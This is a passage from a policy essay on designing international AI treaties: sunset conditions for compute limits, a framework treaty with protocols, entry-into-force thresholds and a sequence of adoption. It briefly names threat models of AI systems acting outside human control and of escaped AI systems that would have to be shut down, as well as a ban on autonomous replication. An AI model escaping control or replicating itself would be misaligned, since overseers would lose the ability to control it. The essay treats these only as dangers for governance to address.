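| After a fixed period | Low | High | Companies would spend the time preparing for the expiry date |
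| After a period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone could cause an incident to keep the limit in force |
| Once countries have created a joint global AI project | Medium | High | A state whose participation is required could stay out and keep the limit in place |
| Once safety research and society's defences are good enough | High | Medium | Experts may disagree about what is enough |

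Finke recommends that the limit initially last five years. During that time, a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing the limit, which would have to cover AI systems acting outside human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree by then, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it lapse.

This plan is weakest when members disagree. An extension needs their consent, so a government that wanted to start racing again could refuse. If the limit continued until everyone agreed to relax it, a country that was behind could hold back the leader indefinitely, so the leader might never sign. Finke suggests a chosen group of members could decide instead, but any such group would surely include the United States and China.

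Five years may also be too long for a fixed limit, because training methods keep improving. At the rate Epoch AI researchers estimated, a permitted training run at the end of the term could match one that would have needed about 180 times as much computing power at the start.

Finke also suggests that a ban on a dangerous ability, such as autonomous replication, might not need a condition for relaxing it, because it targets the danger directly. A computing limit is only a proxy for the danger, so a treaty could make the ban permanent and the limit temporary.

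Separate agreements limit the damage when a state leaves one of them. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles. Russia abandoned START II, an arms-reduction treaty that had never taken effect, but the original START treaty and its inspections continued until 2009. If one document had contained all these rules, the United States would have had to keep the limits it disliked or give up the inspections too. However, separate agreements are also easier to leave, because a state that leaves one doesn't lose the benefits of the others.

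### A framework treaty with protocols

A framework treaty with separate protocols would combine some advantages of both approaches. States would first join a short treaty that set up shared institutions and procedures. They would then adopt each red line as a protocol binding only the states that accepted it.

| Part | What it would contain | How states would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework treaty | Shared definitions, a testing body, incident reporting and an annual meeting | By amendment, which each state must ratify |
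| Protocol | One prohibition, with its own members, starting conditions and exit rules | By amendment among its members |
| Technical annex | Computing limits, tests and passing scores | By a vote of the protocol's members |

If the members wanted to ban the publication of models that give serious biological uplift, the protocol would contain the ban and its annex would name the tests. If a new model passed the tests but still proved dangerous, the members could change the annex by vote within weeks, without changing the ban. The United States and China would probably each demand a veto over votes on their own developers. That would slow the process, but less than requiring every member to ratify each change.

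Negotiators could still trade one red line for another. Two protocols could each state that they take effect only when both have enough members, which would recreate the exchange between A and B. The framework could also require every state to accept at least two protocols, as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons does, so that no government could join without accepting any prohibition.

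The conditions for a treaty to take effect would be crucial. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty names 44 states that must ratify it first, so any one of them can keep it out of force. A training limit could instead follow the Montreal Protocol on ozone and take effect once its members held a set share of the world's AI computing power, say 87 per cent. No smaller country could then delay the limit alone. On the UN panel's estimates, that threshold would require both the United States and China, since all countries except China, including the United States, together have only about 85 per cent.

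A framework could leave the existing forums in place. The nuclear powers could keep their own text on command systems, and the talks on autonomous weapons could stay in Geneva. The main danger is that governments might spend years designing institutions and then present an empty framework as a solution. They should therefore open the framework for signature only when its first protocol is ready.

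### An order of adoption

The United States and China should start with the rule on nuclear warning and launch decisions. It would be useful on its own, only a few states need to accept it, and the two governments have already agreed on part of the text. They should also get their incident channel working and agree on common tests for dangerous models. Neither measure is a red line, but both governments would need the experience of working together on them before relying on each other to obey one.

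The publication ban and the training limit should come next and start on the same day. At first, the training limit could cover only the largest data centres, which are hard to hide. The two governments could then open a framework treaty to all countries, and one of its first protocols could require members to shut down escaped AI systems. A permanent ban on superintelligence should come last, once inspectors have shown that they can enforce a training limit. Other countries can adopt rules on autonomous weapons or cyberattacks without waiting for any of this.

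This order puts the most dangerous technology last, which is a serious drawback if superintelligence is only a few years away. A government that believes it is that close should press for the linked pair immediately and treat the earlier steps as optional. The draft superintelligence agreement by MIRI researchers would be a reasonable starting text.

Governments should also decide in advance what would make them change the plan:

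| Step | What might happen | What to do then |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear rule | No text by the end of 2027 | Continue with the other steps, which do not depend on it |
| Incident channel | A government ignores a serious warning | Require inspections before any limit takes effect |
| Publication ban | An open-weight model already gives serious uplift | Ban the next level of ability, and tighten controls on laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA |
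| Training limit | The United States refuses any limit | Seek the publication ban alone and offer China something else in return |
| Training limit | Small, hidden clusters become sufficient | Stop relying on computing limits and regulate research and dangerous abilities directly |
| Framework treaty | No protocol is ready after a year of talks | Suspend the talks and return to smaller agreements |

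Negotiators would have to choose China's compensation carefully. More advanced chips would be an obvious offer, but they would also let Chinese companies train larger models.

A disaster could justify switching from separate agreements to one comprehensive treaty. The Cuban missile crisis made both superpowers more willing to accept a test ban in 1963, and a serious AI incident might raise the chance of a comprehensive treaty well above 15 per cent. In the example with five red lines, the comprehensive treaty becomes the better choice when that chance reaches 40 per cent, or a lower figure if the lines depend on one another. Governments should have a complete draft ready before such an incident, because the political will might last only a few months.
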